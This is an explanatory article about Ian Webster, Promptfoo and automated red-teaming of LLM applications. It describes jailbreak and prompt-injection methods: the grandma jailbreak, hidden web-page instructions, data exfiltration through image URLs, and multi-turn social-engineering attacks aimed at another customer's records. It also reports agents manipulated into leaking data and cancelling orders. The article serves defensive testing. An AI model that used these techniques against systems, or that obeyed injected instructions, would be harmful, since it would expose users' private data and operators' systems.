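# Ian Webster on automated red-teaming as routine security practice for AI applications

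## Who is Ian Webster, and what does he want AI developers to do?

Ian Webster is a software engineer who co-founded Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing products that run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He was Promptfoo's chief executive when OpenAI agreed to buy the company in March 2026. He advises anyone building such a product to attack it before strangers do, use software to carry out the attacks, and repeat them every time the product changes.

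In a July 2025 funding announcement, *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack*, Webster and his co-founder Michael D'Angelo predicted that "continuous adversarial testing will become as fundamental as unit tests in traditional software". A unit test is a few lines of code that check one small piece of a program, such as whether a sales-tax function returns the right number for a price of 100. Programmers keep hundreds or thousands of these tests. In a practice known as continuous integration, or CI, a server runs them all whenever somebody changes the code, and the change is rejected if a test fails. Webster and D'Angelo want AI products to be tested the same way. A new model, a reworded instruction or a newly connected tool would set off a round of attacks, and the results would either block the release or let it through with a safety report attached. They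 were selling this kind of testing when they made the prediction, and they acknowledge that it still looks like specialist work.

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its failures before real attackers or users do. Two common methods are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, often by putting a forbidden request inside a story. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if the developer had written it. Webster gives an example of prompt injection in *Testing AI's "Lethal Trifecta" with Promptfoo*. A user asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page, which contains a hidden instruction to fetch the user's private data and email it to a stranger. In September 2025, Webster thought there was a very good chance the assistant would obey. Many companies defend their applications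 with guardrails, which filter inputs and outputs while people are using the application.

### A chatbot for 200 million people

Webster worked on other kinds of software before he turned to security. According to AI Engineer's *Ian Webster*, a conference biography, he worked at Google, built an asteroid database that the company Planetary Resources acquired in 2013, and co-founded Zenysis, which makes data software for governments facing health emergencies. At the chat service Discord, he started the team that serves outside developers, then moved to LLM products and helped build Clyde, a chatbot that Discord rolled out in 2023 to an audience of about 200 million.

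Webster said in *Iterating on LLM apps at scale* (2024) that making sure Clyde didn't teach children to build bombs was harder than working with the model or designing the product. Launches were repeatedly delayed while his team waited for sign-off from the people responsible for security, legal, safety and sometimes policy. Those people needed some measure of the risk before release, and without a system for testing, his team would have discovered most failures in front of users. He calculated that even a one-in-a-million failure would happen two hundred times at Discord's size.

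Discord's users also enjoyed breaking the chatbot. One of them found the trick now called the grandma jailbreak, in which a user asks the chatbot to play a fondly remembered dead grandmother and, in that role, it gives dangerous instructions that it would refuse to give if asked directly. The technology press loved the trick, and Webster describes himself as its first victim.

His team responded by making testing routine, with an eval for every proposed code change. An eval is a repeatable test that gives the system set inputs and scores its outputs. In the simplest version, a developer pasted a link to the results next to the change. Webster wanted evals to be small, quick and dull. To check that Clyde sounded casual, the team tested whether its replies began with a lowercase letter, which he estimated achieved more than 80 per cent of the goal with about one per cent of the work. For web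 search, he would test separately whether the chatbot decided to search at the right moments and whether it could summarise a fixed page. Privacy rules prevented the team from turning users' live conversations into new tests, so Webster collected failures from staff trials and public complaints.

Webster also considered testing before release more important than filtering live traffic, although he saw more people working on filters. He offers little argument for this in the talk. He gives a better one in his 2025 post, where he points out that even a robust filter may catch only the attack patterns its makers already know, while an attacker can rephrase endlessly. Testing also has a practical advantage that fits his story about sign-off, because a filter that starts running at launch gives a company lawyer nothing to review beforehand. Still, his experience with Clyde explains his view better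 than it supports it, since Clyde is a single product that he ran himself and described from memory, and he gave no count of the failures that the evals caught.

Promptfoo grew out of this period. Webster described the first version to one of his investors as "just something that I was doing for fun on the side" in Insight Partners' *How Promptfoo is restoring trust and security in generative AI* (2025). The first public release came in 2023, and the company followed in 2024.

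### The free car and the wrong customer's records

Webster bases much of his case on a distinction between risks at the model layer and risks at the application layer. Model-layer risks are in the language model itself, so they appear in any product that uses it. Application-layer risks come from what a developer connects to the model, such as instructions, company data, or tools that can look things up and take actions. In *Promptfoo Raises $5M to Fix Vulnerabilities in AI Applications*, Webster lists AIs that promise free cars, customer service agents that reveal database information, and homework tutors that spout political opinions. A sales bot that gives away a car harms the dealer without breaking any safety rule that the model's maker trained into it.

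The support agent is the more serious case. Suppose a company lets its agent look up orders through an account that can read every customer's orders, and relies on a written instruction to keep the agent to the right one. The safety of every customer's records then depends on how the model interprets that instruction. *Why social engineering now works on machines* discusses a similar real failure. Joel de la Garza, who interviewed Webster for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, described a software supplier that had added an AI query box to the firm's data. The box declined a request for another firm's report by name, but when someone asked for "my report", it cycled through data belonging to the supplier's other customers. Webster replied that he heard about this scenario more than any other. He added that jailbreaks and injections are only techniques, and that an attacker has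 many other ways to reach the same broken access control.

Webster has written that the lab that made the model doesn't catch this because the big AI companies' red teams "don't always care about the same things as application developers". OpenAI's account of its GPT-5 testing fits that explanation. The company arranged outside assessments of long-running autonomy, deception, laboratory planning in biology and offensive hacking, none of which would show whether a dealership's bot gives away cars. A simpler and more important reason is that the lab has never seen the dealership's instructions and has no access to its database, so it could not run the test even if it wanted to.

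The layers are less separate than the slogan suggests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reported that OpenAI uses an in-house automated attacker to harden its models against prompt injection but has not shared it. A hardened model helps every application that runs on it, but it doesn't fix a support agent's excessive permissions.

### When testing is the wrong remedy

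Webster's favourite way to think about agents, which are LLMs that can take actions, comes from the software developer and writer Simon Willison, who coined the phrase "lethal trifecta". An agent has the trifecta if it

- takes in untrusted content,
- can reach sensitive data, and
- has some way to send data out.

With all three in place, an attacker can plant instructions in the content that make the agent collect the data and send it to the attacker. The parts are easy to miss. Untrusted content includes web pages and shared documents as well as what users type. Data can even leave through an image. If the chat window displays images from any web address the model writes, the address can carry stolen text to the attacker's server. Webster recognised the pattern from Discord, where his team's agent had potential access to private channel history, could search the web and could display images.

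Webster calls an agent with all three "fundamentally insecure" in the interview with de la Garza, and tells developers to look for a way to keep only two. In his September 2025 post, he goes further and writes that the only way to stay safe is to avoid the combination entirely. He acknowledges that many products need all three abilities. For those, he recommends assuming the worst, which means removing any tool the agent can do without, building fixed limits into the underlying software to limit the damage a manipulated model can do, and continuing to test.

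That is a large concession from someone who sells tests. An agent with the full trifecta could withstand thirty thousand simulated attacks and, by Webster's account, still be unsafe to trust, because nobody can try every phrasing. The remedy is to redesign the agent, and testing is useful mainly for showing its owners that they need to. Passing a round of attacks is much weaker evidence that an agent is safe than passing a unit test is that a sales-tax function works. Willison leans the same way. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, he mostly agreed with an argument in the *Economist* that people who build on LLMs should think in terms of tolerances and redundancy, as engineers of physical structures do.

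### Rules for uses or rules for models

Webster applied the same preference for the application layer to politics. In August 2024 he appeared on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast with Anjney Midha, one of the firm's partners. Webster and Midha (2024) say in *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams* that perhaps five big labs can afford specialist red teams and everyone else is "left in the dark". Webster therefore wanted open-source tools within reach of every developer and company. He also hoped to shift the conversation from existential threats to harms already occurring in practice. The podcast's summary adds that regulation should target applications and uses, not the models themselves. A few days earlier he had written on Promptfoo's blog that regulation "misses the actual risks to consumers", but he didn't name the regulation he meant.

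Supporters of rules for models answer that some dangers come from the model itself and are present in every product built on it. If a model can help plan a biological attack or break into a network, the developer of a homework tutor can neither measure that ability nor remove it, and someone intent on misuse will ignore rules about how the model may be used. The lab can test for such abilities before release, and OpenAI gave outside testers versions of its models with fewer safeguards so that they could do this.

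Webster's examples of free cars and leaked records don't address this argument. They show that somebody must test applications, but they don't settle whether somebody should also regulate what the labs release. Andreessen Horowitz had also announced its investment in Promptfoo ten days before the podcast came out.

### The sale to OpenAI

Webster has a direct stake in this advice because he sold the product he recommends. Andreessen Horowitz led Promptfoo's $5 million seed round, announced on 23 July 2024, and Insight Partners led its $18.4 million Series A of 29 July 2025. The company gave away the basic tool and sold a version for large organisations. Its user counts deserve some caution because the Series A post gives the number of Fortune 500 customers as "more than 30" in one paragraph and "40+" in another.

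On 9 March OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform where companies create and run AI agents. The purchase was still subject to closing conditions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) gave no price because the companies had not disclosed one. A notice on the project's front page, "Update (March 16, 2026): Promptfoo has joined OpenAI", is the best available evidence of when the deal closed.

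The sale raised concerns because Promptfoo's users included AI labs, Anthropic among them, and one lab now owned a tool that people use to test and compare the others' models. Rashed called this a conflict of interest in *Why I built a neutral LLM eval framework after Promptfoo joined OpenAI*, though he had a competing tool to promote, as his title indicates. The Next Web, which had no such motive, made a similar point in *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, saying that developers had adopted Promptfoo on the understanding that it belonged to no single vendor. On the day of the announcement, Webster and D'Angelo had promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep the tool open source and keep supporting a diverse range of providers and models.

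So far they have kept the promise in every way an outsider can easily check. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) reports that on 9 November Promptfoo still had its MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and resell the code. Its latest release was two weeks old, and developers had changed the code that same day. AppSec Santa records a release that added support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. If OpenAI ever let support for rivals' models lapse, other programmers could copy the code and maintain that support themselves, though presumably without the attack models that Promptfoo trained for itself.

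On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) told developers that it was winding down Evals, its in-house product for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo instead. Customers had to rebuild their tests by hand. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evals became read-only on 31 October, with the shutdown set for 30 November. The change made those customers less dependent on OpenAI, since Evals ran on OpenAI's platform and Promptfoo runs on a developer's own machine with whichever company's model the developer picks.

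OpenAI also has commercial reasons to hold back the open-source version of Promptfoo. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a managed service for large customers, called OpenAI Red Teaming, and directs everyone else to open-source Promptfoo. OpenAI could in time reserve its best attacks for paying customers, or put less effort into tests that make its own models look bad, and the licence would not show either change. A company concerned about this can run a second tool as a check. Two of the best-known alternatives, garak and PyRIT, come from NVIDIA and Microsoft, which also have AI businesses. Inspect comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell.

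## Why does he say one-off manual testing falls short?

Webster argues against a familiar routine in which a company has a few people attack its application shortly before launch, fixes what they find and moves on. In his talks and posts, he gives four reasons why this isn't enough. A handful of people can try very few inputs, even rare failures happen often in a popular product, long conversations take up testers' time, and the next change to the product can invalidate the results. He usually presents these reasons together as a case for testing that is both automated and repeated. They are better considered separately, because not all of them support both automation and repetition, and rare failures are a problem for automated testing too.

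### Two dozen conversations or 30,000

A chatbot accepts anything a person can write, unlike a login form, which accepts only a name and a password. TBPN Digest's *Promptfoo raises $18.4M Series A from Insight Partners and a16z* (2025), a summary of an interview, quotes Webster as calling the attack surface of an AI application (everything an attacker can try to exploit) "all of human language and then some". In his conversation with de la Garza, Webster compared the couple of dozen chats that human testers might have with an application to the 30,000 that Promptfoo's software can have.

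Suppose each conversation independently has the same chance, p, of exposing a certain failure. The chance that one conversation misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that n conversations all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one exposes it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 24 tries find it | Chance that 30,000 tries find it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | almost 100% |
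| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 3% |

Webster is right by a huge margin about failures that occur once in a thousand tries. If a failure occurs only once in a million, the software still misses it 97 times out of 100, despite making 1,250 times as many tries as the people. A 95 per cent chance of catching it would take about three million tries.

Webster's own example is a one-in-a-million failure, which 30,000 simulated conversations are unlikely to find. Such rare failures still matter at Discord's scale. His figure of 200 assumes one exchange per user, so ten exchanges each would produce 2,000. Even if an application passed all 30,000 tests, its owners could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 200 million exchanges would produce 20,000 failures. A product that large also needs checks on live traffic. Webster's team scored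 a number of Clyde's live replies and sent the results to the monitoring software that Discord already used.

### Attackers don't choose at random

Real attackers read each reply and adjust their next attempt, which can make a rare failure much easier to find than the table suggests. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *GPT-Red*, the paper on OpenAI's in-house automated attacker, using an ordinary model as the attacker. They gave it a fixed number of queries to the target, either as separate tries or as a sequence in which it could learn from each result. It succeeded more often with the sequence, and the difference was clearest when the number of queries was large.

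*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reports that in the scenarios where an automated search succeeded, it needed a median of 13 queries to get a prompt injection past Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defences, and 58 for GPT-5 Mini. A determined attacker may therefore need only an afternoon to find a failure that ordinary users would meet once in a million conversations. Testers who search in the same way can find such failures just as quickly.

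But a search can also repeat itself. If 30,000 conversations are all variations on one idea, they test little more than that idea. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes this as a typical weakness of earlier automated attackers, which often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and they got more variety by training against many targets at once. The search that Nasr and colleagues ran usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 permitted queries. Webster's figure of 30,000 measures effort, so a customer who wants to know how wide a range of attacks the software tried has to look at how different the conversations were.

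### Going back to the first message

Webster says some failures appear only after 30 or 50 messages, especially data leaks and broken access controls, where the tester starts with small talk and gradually leads the application towards the weak spot. If the application refuses at turn 12, a human has to reproduce the whole conversation from the beginning. Webster put the total at "hundreds or thousands of hours". He had also seen long conversations change a chatbot's behaviour at Discord, where his team found that cheaper models slowly drifted from Clyde's instructions back to a generic personality that people hated. The team countered this by inserting an occasional reply from GPT-4, a stronger model.

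His estimate of the hours is plausible. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven expert red-teamers worked a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model. They averaged about 20 attacks an hour, at $7 each. At that pace, 30,000 attacks would take about 1,500 hours and cost more than $200,000, and conversations of 50 messages would surely take longer. One automated run can cost anything from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, according to *LLM red teaming*, Promptfoo's guide for developers.

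Those figures compare the cost per attempt, but a buyer cares about the cost per success. The experts' successes cost about $52 each, which seems cheap compared with a leak of customer records. A simple script could also take over some of the routine labour by replaying the first eleven messages and handing the conversation back to a person at the twelfth, although the application might answer differently the second time. The hours that manual testing takes are therefore a reason to give testers better tools, but only sometimes a reason to do without testers.

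Microsoft's red team took roughly that course. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write that the number of products and the widening range of risks had made fully manual testing impractical. They now use PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool, to write variations on an attack, run them and score the replies. People still decide which risks matter, design attacks that combine weaknesses in several parts of a system, and judge answers that call for expertise or tact, such as medical advice or a chatbot's reply to someone who has lost a relative. The team warns against using the tools to remove people from the process.

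### What a change can undo

Webster's best argument is that test results go out of date. He and D'Angelo write that "manual testing can't keep pace" with AI systems that keep gaining new parts, so they want a new round of attacks with every change.

Clyde told Webster that his team was tempted to add a special case to the chatbot's instructions for every failure the evals found. After a while the additions stopped helping, then made things worse, and the team got better results by deleting much of what it had written. He also warned that instructions written for one company's model work poorly on another's until someone reworks them. A developer might make any of these ordinary edits without thinking of it as a security decision.

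Changing the model is riskier because the developer doesn't control what changed. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, a December 2025 post on Promptfoo's blog, Guangshuo Zang warned that an upgrade can alter which requests a model refuses, how it follows instructions and how it uses tools. Promptfoo sells the remedy, but tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models by Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. The larger models were generally better at following users' instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it more likely to follow a malicious instruction. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan and a member of OpenAI's board, says that models have not traditionally become safer just by becoming bigger; their makers have to train them to be safer.

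Upgrading to a newer model can help a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that one class of prompt injection succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who moved from the older model to the newer one would probably have gained protection against that attack without any other work. But the upgrade might also have changed how a support agent handles a request for somebody else's order, and the developer would have to test the agent to find out.

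### Do machines find more than people?

All this would matter less if human testers found many more flaws per attempt than software does. The evidence on that has shifted quickly, and all of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 hacking challenges, recorded between February 2024 and March 2025. They work at Dreadnode, which ran the challenges and which Agent Security Index lists as a commercial red-teaming vendor. People who used any automation solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they took on, against 47.6 per cent for people working by hand. When manual work succeeded, it was quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 with automation.

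The comparison between automated and manual attempts isn't entirely fair. People chose whether to write a script, so the gap may partly reflect skill or stubbornness. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, and more than half of the results counted as automated came from people who also worked by hand. Persistence may explain much of people's success. Only 1.97 per cent of all attempts succeeded, yet people eventually solved 48.79 per cent of the challenges they tried. They made about 32 attempts per challenge on average, and 32 independent tries at 1.97 per cent would have a 47 per cent chance of at least one success, even if nobody learned from earlier tries. This estimate is crude because the challenges varied enormously in difficulty, but it fits Webster's view that the number of attempts matters.

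Nasr and colleagues got the opposite result when they compared automated search with stronger human attackers. They held a contest with more than 500 participants and ran their search on 29 of the same scenarios, each pairing a model with a defence. Together, the participants broke all 29, while the search broke 69 per cent, using up to 800 queries per scenario. Hundreds of people might have attempted a scenario on which the search had a single run, so individual results are more useful to a company hiring one or two testers. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75 per cent, and the search beat the other two.

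By July 2026, specially trained software was well ahead of people at prompt injection. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a 2025 contest and set GPT-Red, its automated attacker, against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human contestants. After practising on a simulation, it then attacked a working AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, each an application-layer failure of the sort Webster warns about. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

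OpenAI has owned Promptfoo since March and has an obvious interest in this result. It also keeps GPT-Red to itself, so the 84 per cent is weak evidence about the attackers that a Promptfoo customer can run. Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likewise treats manual work as critical for discovering new kinds of attack. The paper also examines when success rates from different tests can be compared. The 69.5, 69 and 84 per cent don't form a trend, because one study counted challenges that individuals solved, another counted scenarios that anyone in a crowd could break, and the targets were different models.

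The labs still pay for human attackers. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that Gray Swan's largest competition yet, in October, offered $300,000 in prizes funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Its rules require a human participant to drive each AI agent, even though Gray Swan has its own automated attacker, Shade. Kolter told Latent Space that Shade was now "quite a bit better" than people at breaking models. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, immediately qualified this, saying that Shade finds more failures in a fixed time on specific tasks but isn't yet superhuman.

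The prize money is weaker evidence of human superiority than it looks, since Kolter also said that training a specialised attacker takes lots of data from skilled people. The sponsors may be paying for training data as much as for tests. They need skilled people for both, but Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer are now both able and willing to do the work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that badly designed automation could hold back the growth of human expertise.

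### Repeating a test and automating it

A company can decide separately whether to repeat its tests and whether to automate them. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked an image generator for gender bias by sending each prompt 50 times, because the same prompt can produce a different picture each time, and then labelling the pictures by hand. Promptfoo's guide offers both one-off and continuous automated runs.

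Webster's arguments about breadth and hours are reasons to automate testing, even for a product that never changes. His argument about change is a reason to repeat the tests, but it doesn't settle whether people or software should run them. Repeated testing calls for automation when developers change things often. Webster wanted it to be easy for them to run dozens of evals a day, and nobody will commission a $20,000 expert exercise for each reworded instruction. But a company that updates a simple chatbot twice a year could reasonably bring the same testers back each time.

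Even Promptfoo says in its guide that "human ingenuity is still useful, especially for known problem areas". The researchers, by contrast, value people most for finding problems nobody knew about. Both uses make sense, and neither requires a person to test every change. Software can do that, and people can test when the company designs the application and again when it gives the agent a new power, such as access to customer records or the ability to send email.

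## How does software generate the attacks, grade the replies and run at every change?

An automated red-team run needs an attacking model to write messages to the application under test and a grader to decide whether each reply counts as a failure. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a loop in which the software sends an attack, grades the reply and uses the result to write the next attack, until it finds a failure or runs out of attempts. In his 2024 talk, Webster showed an early version in which a judge guided an attacking model on how to reword a request that the chatbot had refused.

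Suppose a travel company has built an assistant that looks up bookings, changes flights and answers questions about luggage. The assistant must never show one customer another customer's booking.

### From a description to an attack

The developer begins by writing what Promptfoo calls the purpose, a description of the application in ordinary language, including who uses it and what they may see. For the travel assistant, the purpose might say that the user is a logged-in customer who may see their own bookings and general fare information, but nobody else's name, itinerary or payment details. The developer can also define separate contexts, perhaps one for customers and one for staff who handle many people's bookings, and the software tests and grades each according to its own description.

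Plugins turn the description into test goals. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists dozens of them, and three suit this case. The first tests whether a user can reach somebody else's records, the second whether the assistant respects users' roles, and the third whether information from one session appears in another. Each plugin writes five tests unless the developer asks for more, so these three produce 15. One goal might be to obtain the itinerary of a customer called Maria Lopez while logged in as somebody else.

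A strategy determines how that goal reaches the assistant. The simplest sends the request as written. Others disguise it in an unusual encoding or spread it over a long conversation that starts with luggage and gradually turns to Lopez's trip. Webster says the most successful approach is often social engineering, which uses the pretexts and pressure of con artists. If the assistant refuses, the attacking model reads the refusal and tries another pretext.

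Webster and de la Garza contrasted this with SATAN, an early network scanner that connected to a server and checked it for known weaknesses. Such scanners rely on signatures, or stored patterns of known attacks. Webster said Promptfoo has none and generates everything "on the fly" for each application. That matters for Lopez's booking because no stored list of attacks contains the travel company's customers or its rules about who may see what. But he overstated the contrast, since several of Promptfoo's plugins use published collections of attack prompts, which are much closer to signatures.

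### Grading the reply

The grader is also a language model, GPT-5 by default. It reads the assistant's reply alongside the purpose and gives a score from 0 for a complete breach to 1 for a clean pass. The more elaborate strategies use the score to help steer the next attempt. The final report lists each kind of failure with its severity, the attack that caused it and suggested fixes.

The purpose therefore affects both the attacks and the grades. If the developer doesn't mention that relatives travelling on one booking may all see it, the grader will flag proper replies. Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* attributes most grading mistakes to missing context of this kind. The company recommends writing a fuller description, providing sample replies with the right verdicts, and correcting wrong verdicts by hand.

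The developer may not need a model to grade replies for the worst failure. They can put a fictitious customer in the test database, with a booking reference that appears nowhere else, and fail any reply that contains that reference. *ACEA* (2026), a paper on a system that pits attacking software against defending software, uses the same idea. If the testers have declared such a marker in advance, an exact match decides the result, and a model grades only what the markers can't resolve. The check is very reliable when the assistant copies out the reference, but it misses a reply that reveals a customer's plans without it, such as one saying that Lopez will be in Lisbon next week.

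### What sets off a run, and what blocks a release?

Webster wants each change "either blocked or promoted with a signed safety report", as he put it in SiliconANGLE's *Promptfoo raises $18.4M to build AI security and evaluation platform* (2025). Most of the tools for this now exist. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* gives developers examples to copy. In one, a proposed change to the application's prompts triggers an eval, and a single failure blocks the change. Another requires a 95 per cent pass rate.

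In the company's examples, the red-team attacks run on a different timetable, either once a day or when somebody starts them by hand. A daily scan can reveal that a new release leaks bookings, but by then customers are using it. It can also catch a change that the model's supplier made without telling anyone, which a test run only after the travel company's own edits would miss.

The eval in the example also runs only when someone changes the prompts folder or Promptfoo's configuration file. If a programmer rewrote the code that fetches bookings and accidentally dropped the check on whose booking it was, the eval wouldn't run. A developer has to choose to widen the trigger, or to run the attacks at every change too.

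Promptfoo produces reports for people and for other software, and developers can tag each one with the exact version of the code it covers. The guide includes no step for signing them. A digital signature would let a customer or auditor confirm who issued a report and that nobody had altered it since. The travel company could add one with ordinary signing tools, but it would not show how good the tests were.

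Once an attack has exposed Lopez's booking, the company will want to repeat it after every change. Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* describes a feature that adds an application's previously failed tests to its next run. But the feature selects only a limited number of old failures for each plugin, and it reads them from a database on the local machine, which a colleague's computer or a freshly started CI server won't have. For a permanent record, it's safer to write the failure out as an eval and store it with the code.

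Promptfoo's range of a few cents to hundreds of dollars a run is too wide to budget with. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise figure for NVIDIA's scanner, garak: about $20 for a scan of up to 1,800 replies, roughly a quarter of it for the model that graded them. At that price, a team that tested 20 changes a day would spend about $400 a day. A typical run also takes about 20 minutes, five to write the attacks and 15 to carry them out, according to Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications*.

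### Is it like a unit test?

Webster wanted evals to be small, simple and, where possible, deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result. He also wanted them to run on the developer's own machine, even on an aeroplane. A red-team run fails most of these requirements. By default, Promptfoo's software uses the company's cloud service to write the attacks, and the attacks, replies and grades can all differ from one run to the next. A developer can use a local model instead, but according to Promptfoo, the setting for this makes the same model write the attacks and grade the replies. The attacks that the model fails to write may then include some that it would also fail to recognise.

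Randomness does the most damage when a single failure blocks a release. Suppose the travel company runs 200 independent checks on each change, and each check wrongly fails 0.5 per cent of the time. A sound release gets through only if all 200 pass, which has a probability of 0.995^200, or about 37 per cent. The other 63 per cent would be blocked, and developers would soon look for a way round the tests.

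The company could rerun any check that fails and block the release only if it fails again. If the errors are independent, this cuts wrongly blocked releases to about 0.5 per cent. But if an assistant reveals Lopez's booking on 30 per cent of tries, that check would then block it only 9 per cent of the time, down from 30. Rerunning also doesn't correct a grader that misreads the same kind of reply every time. The developer also has to turn off the cache, which saves money by reusing earlier replies, or the second run may return the first one's answers.

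Another remedy is to tolerate some failures. An example in Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* blocks a release when more than 15 per cent of attacks succeed, so a release would still pass if 30 attacks out of 200 succeeded. That might be acceptable for a chatbot that occasionally strays off topic. The limit for customers' bookings has to be zero, which is practical only if the check almost never raises a false alarm. Checking the reply for the fictitious booking reference meets that condition, but asking a model to grade the reply usually raises too many false alarms.

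The same guide suggests rerunning stored attacks every day and writing new ones weekly or monthly. This suits the travel company better than treating everything as a unit test. Tests for known failures that have exact checks can run at every change, much as in Webster's analogy. Searching for unknown failures is slower and gives less certain results, so it is better done on a regular schedule, with somebody to read what it finds.

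### How many of the flagged replies are real failures?

That reader may spend most of the time on false alarms. Suppose the company sends 3,000 attacks, of which 15 expose a booking. Its grader catches 90 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless replies. It will flag 13 or 14 real failures and about 60 harmless replies, so only about 18 per cent of the 73 or so flagged replies will be real failures. At five minutes each, checking them takes about six hours. One or two real failures will probably remain among the 2,900 or so replies that nobody reads.

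*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI-driven security testing, gives the general formula. If π is the share of attacks that truly succeed, η the share of those that the grader catches, and φ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then the proportion of flagged replies that are real is

πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ).

False alarms make up most of the flags when real failures are rare. If 300 of the 3,000 attacks had succeeded, 83 per cent of the replies flagged by the same grader would have been real failures. A developer who fixes most of an application's faults should therefore expect a larger share of the remaining flags to be false alarms.

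The paper also describes a tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that repeated the forbidden phrase. It estimates that simple pattern-matching graders wrongly flag about 30 per cent of harmless replies. In the travel example, such graders would raise about 900 flags, of which 1.5 per cent would be correct.

Long attacks make false alarms more likely. If a grader with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate checks 30 replies, and its errors are independent, it has a 45 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. Because Promptfoo's loop ends when it detects a failure, a false alarm could also stop the attack before it reaches a real leak.

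### How often do graders get it wrong?

The 90 and 2 per cent are invented, and published error rates vary widely. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a security consultancy's trial of Promptfoo on a deliberately flawed chatbot. The chatbot's instructions specified which tools each user could use, but no code enforced the rule. Promptfoo reported that 93.33 per cent of the access tests had passed. A manual check found a breach that the grader had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66 per cent. Those percentages fit a run of 15 tests in which the grader caught one of two breaches. The sample is tiny, but the trial involved the same kind of failure as Lopez's booking.

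In a much larger comparison, Erez and colleagues graded replies from three models both with garak's built-in checks, which are mostly simple rules, and with a language model. The two methods disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of 25 categories of attack, and on more than half in six categories. They then used another model as the reference, after finding that it matched a human's verdicts on 93 per cent of 200 replies. Across the 22 categories, the first language model agreed with that reference 89 per cent of the time and the built-in checks 72 per cent.

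For the grandma jailbreak, which Webster knows from Discord, the language model scored 96 per cent and the simple rules scored 75.5. But the rules did better in four categories, so accuracy as well as cost sometimes justifies Webster's liking for plain deterministic checks.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much worse result. It compared four automated graders with human verdicts on 6,642 replies to attacks and found that the graders did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample included only replies that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to grade. An ordinary run contains many such refusals, so a grader's overall accuracy should be higher. The finding is still a problem for whoever reviews the flagged replies, because those also exclude the easy cases.

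Asking several graders to vote is not a dependable solution. In the same study, graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong grade. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three models was slightly less accurate than the best of the three.

These studies mostly concern harmful content, and people can disagree about what counts as harmful. A developer who asks the grader a clearer question, such as whether a reply contains another customer's flight number, should get more accurate grades than the studies suggest.

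### Can one success rate be compared with another?

Reports often reduce a run to its attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* shows how grading errors distort this number. If α is the true rate, the reported rate will on average be

(share of real failures caught × α) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − α)).

In a hypothetical example from the paper, two systems each fail half the time, and a grader is 80 per cent accurate on both. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it reports failure rates of 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other.

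This could easily happen when the travel company changes models, since the new model may phrase its refusals differently. The reported rate could jump even though the assistant is no less safe. The company should have someone grade a sample of replies from both models before it trusts the difference.

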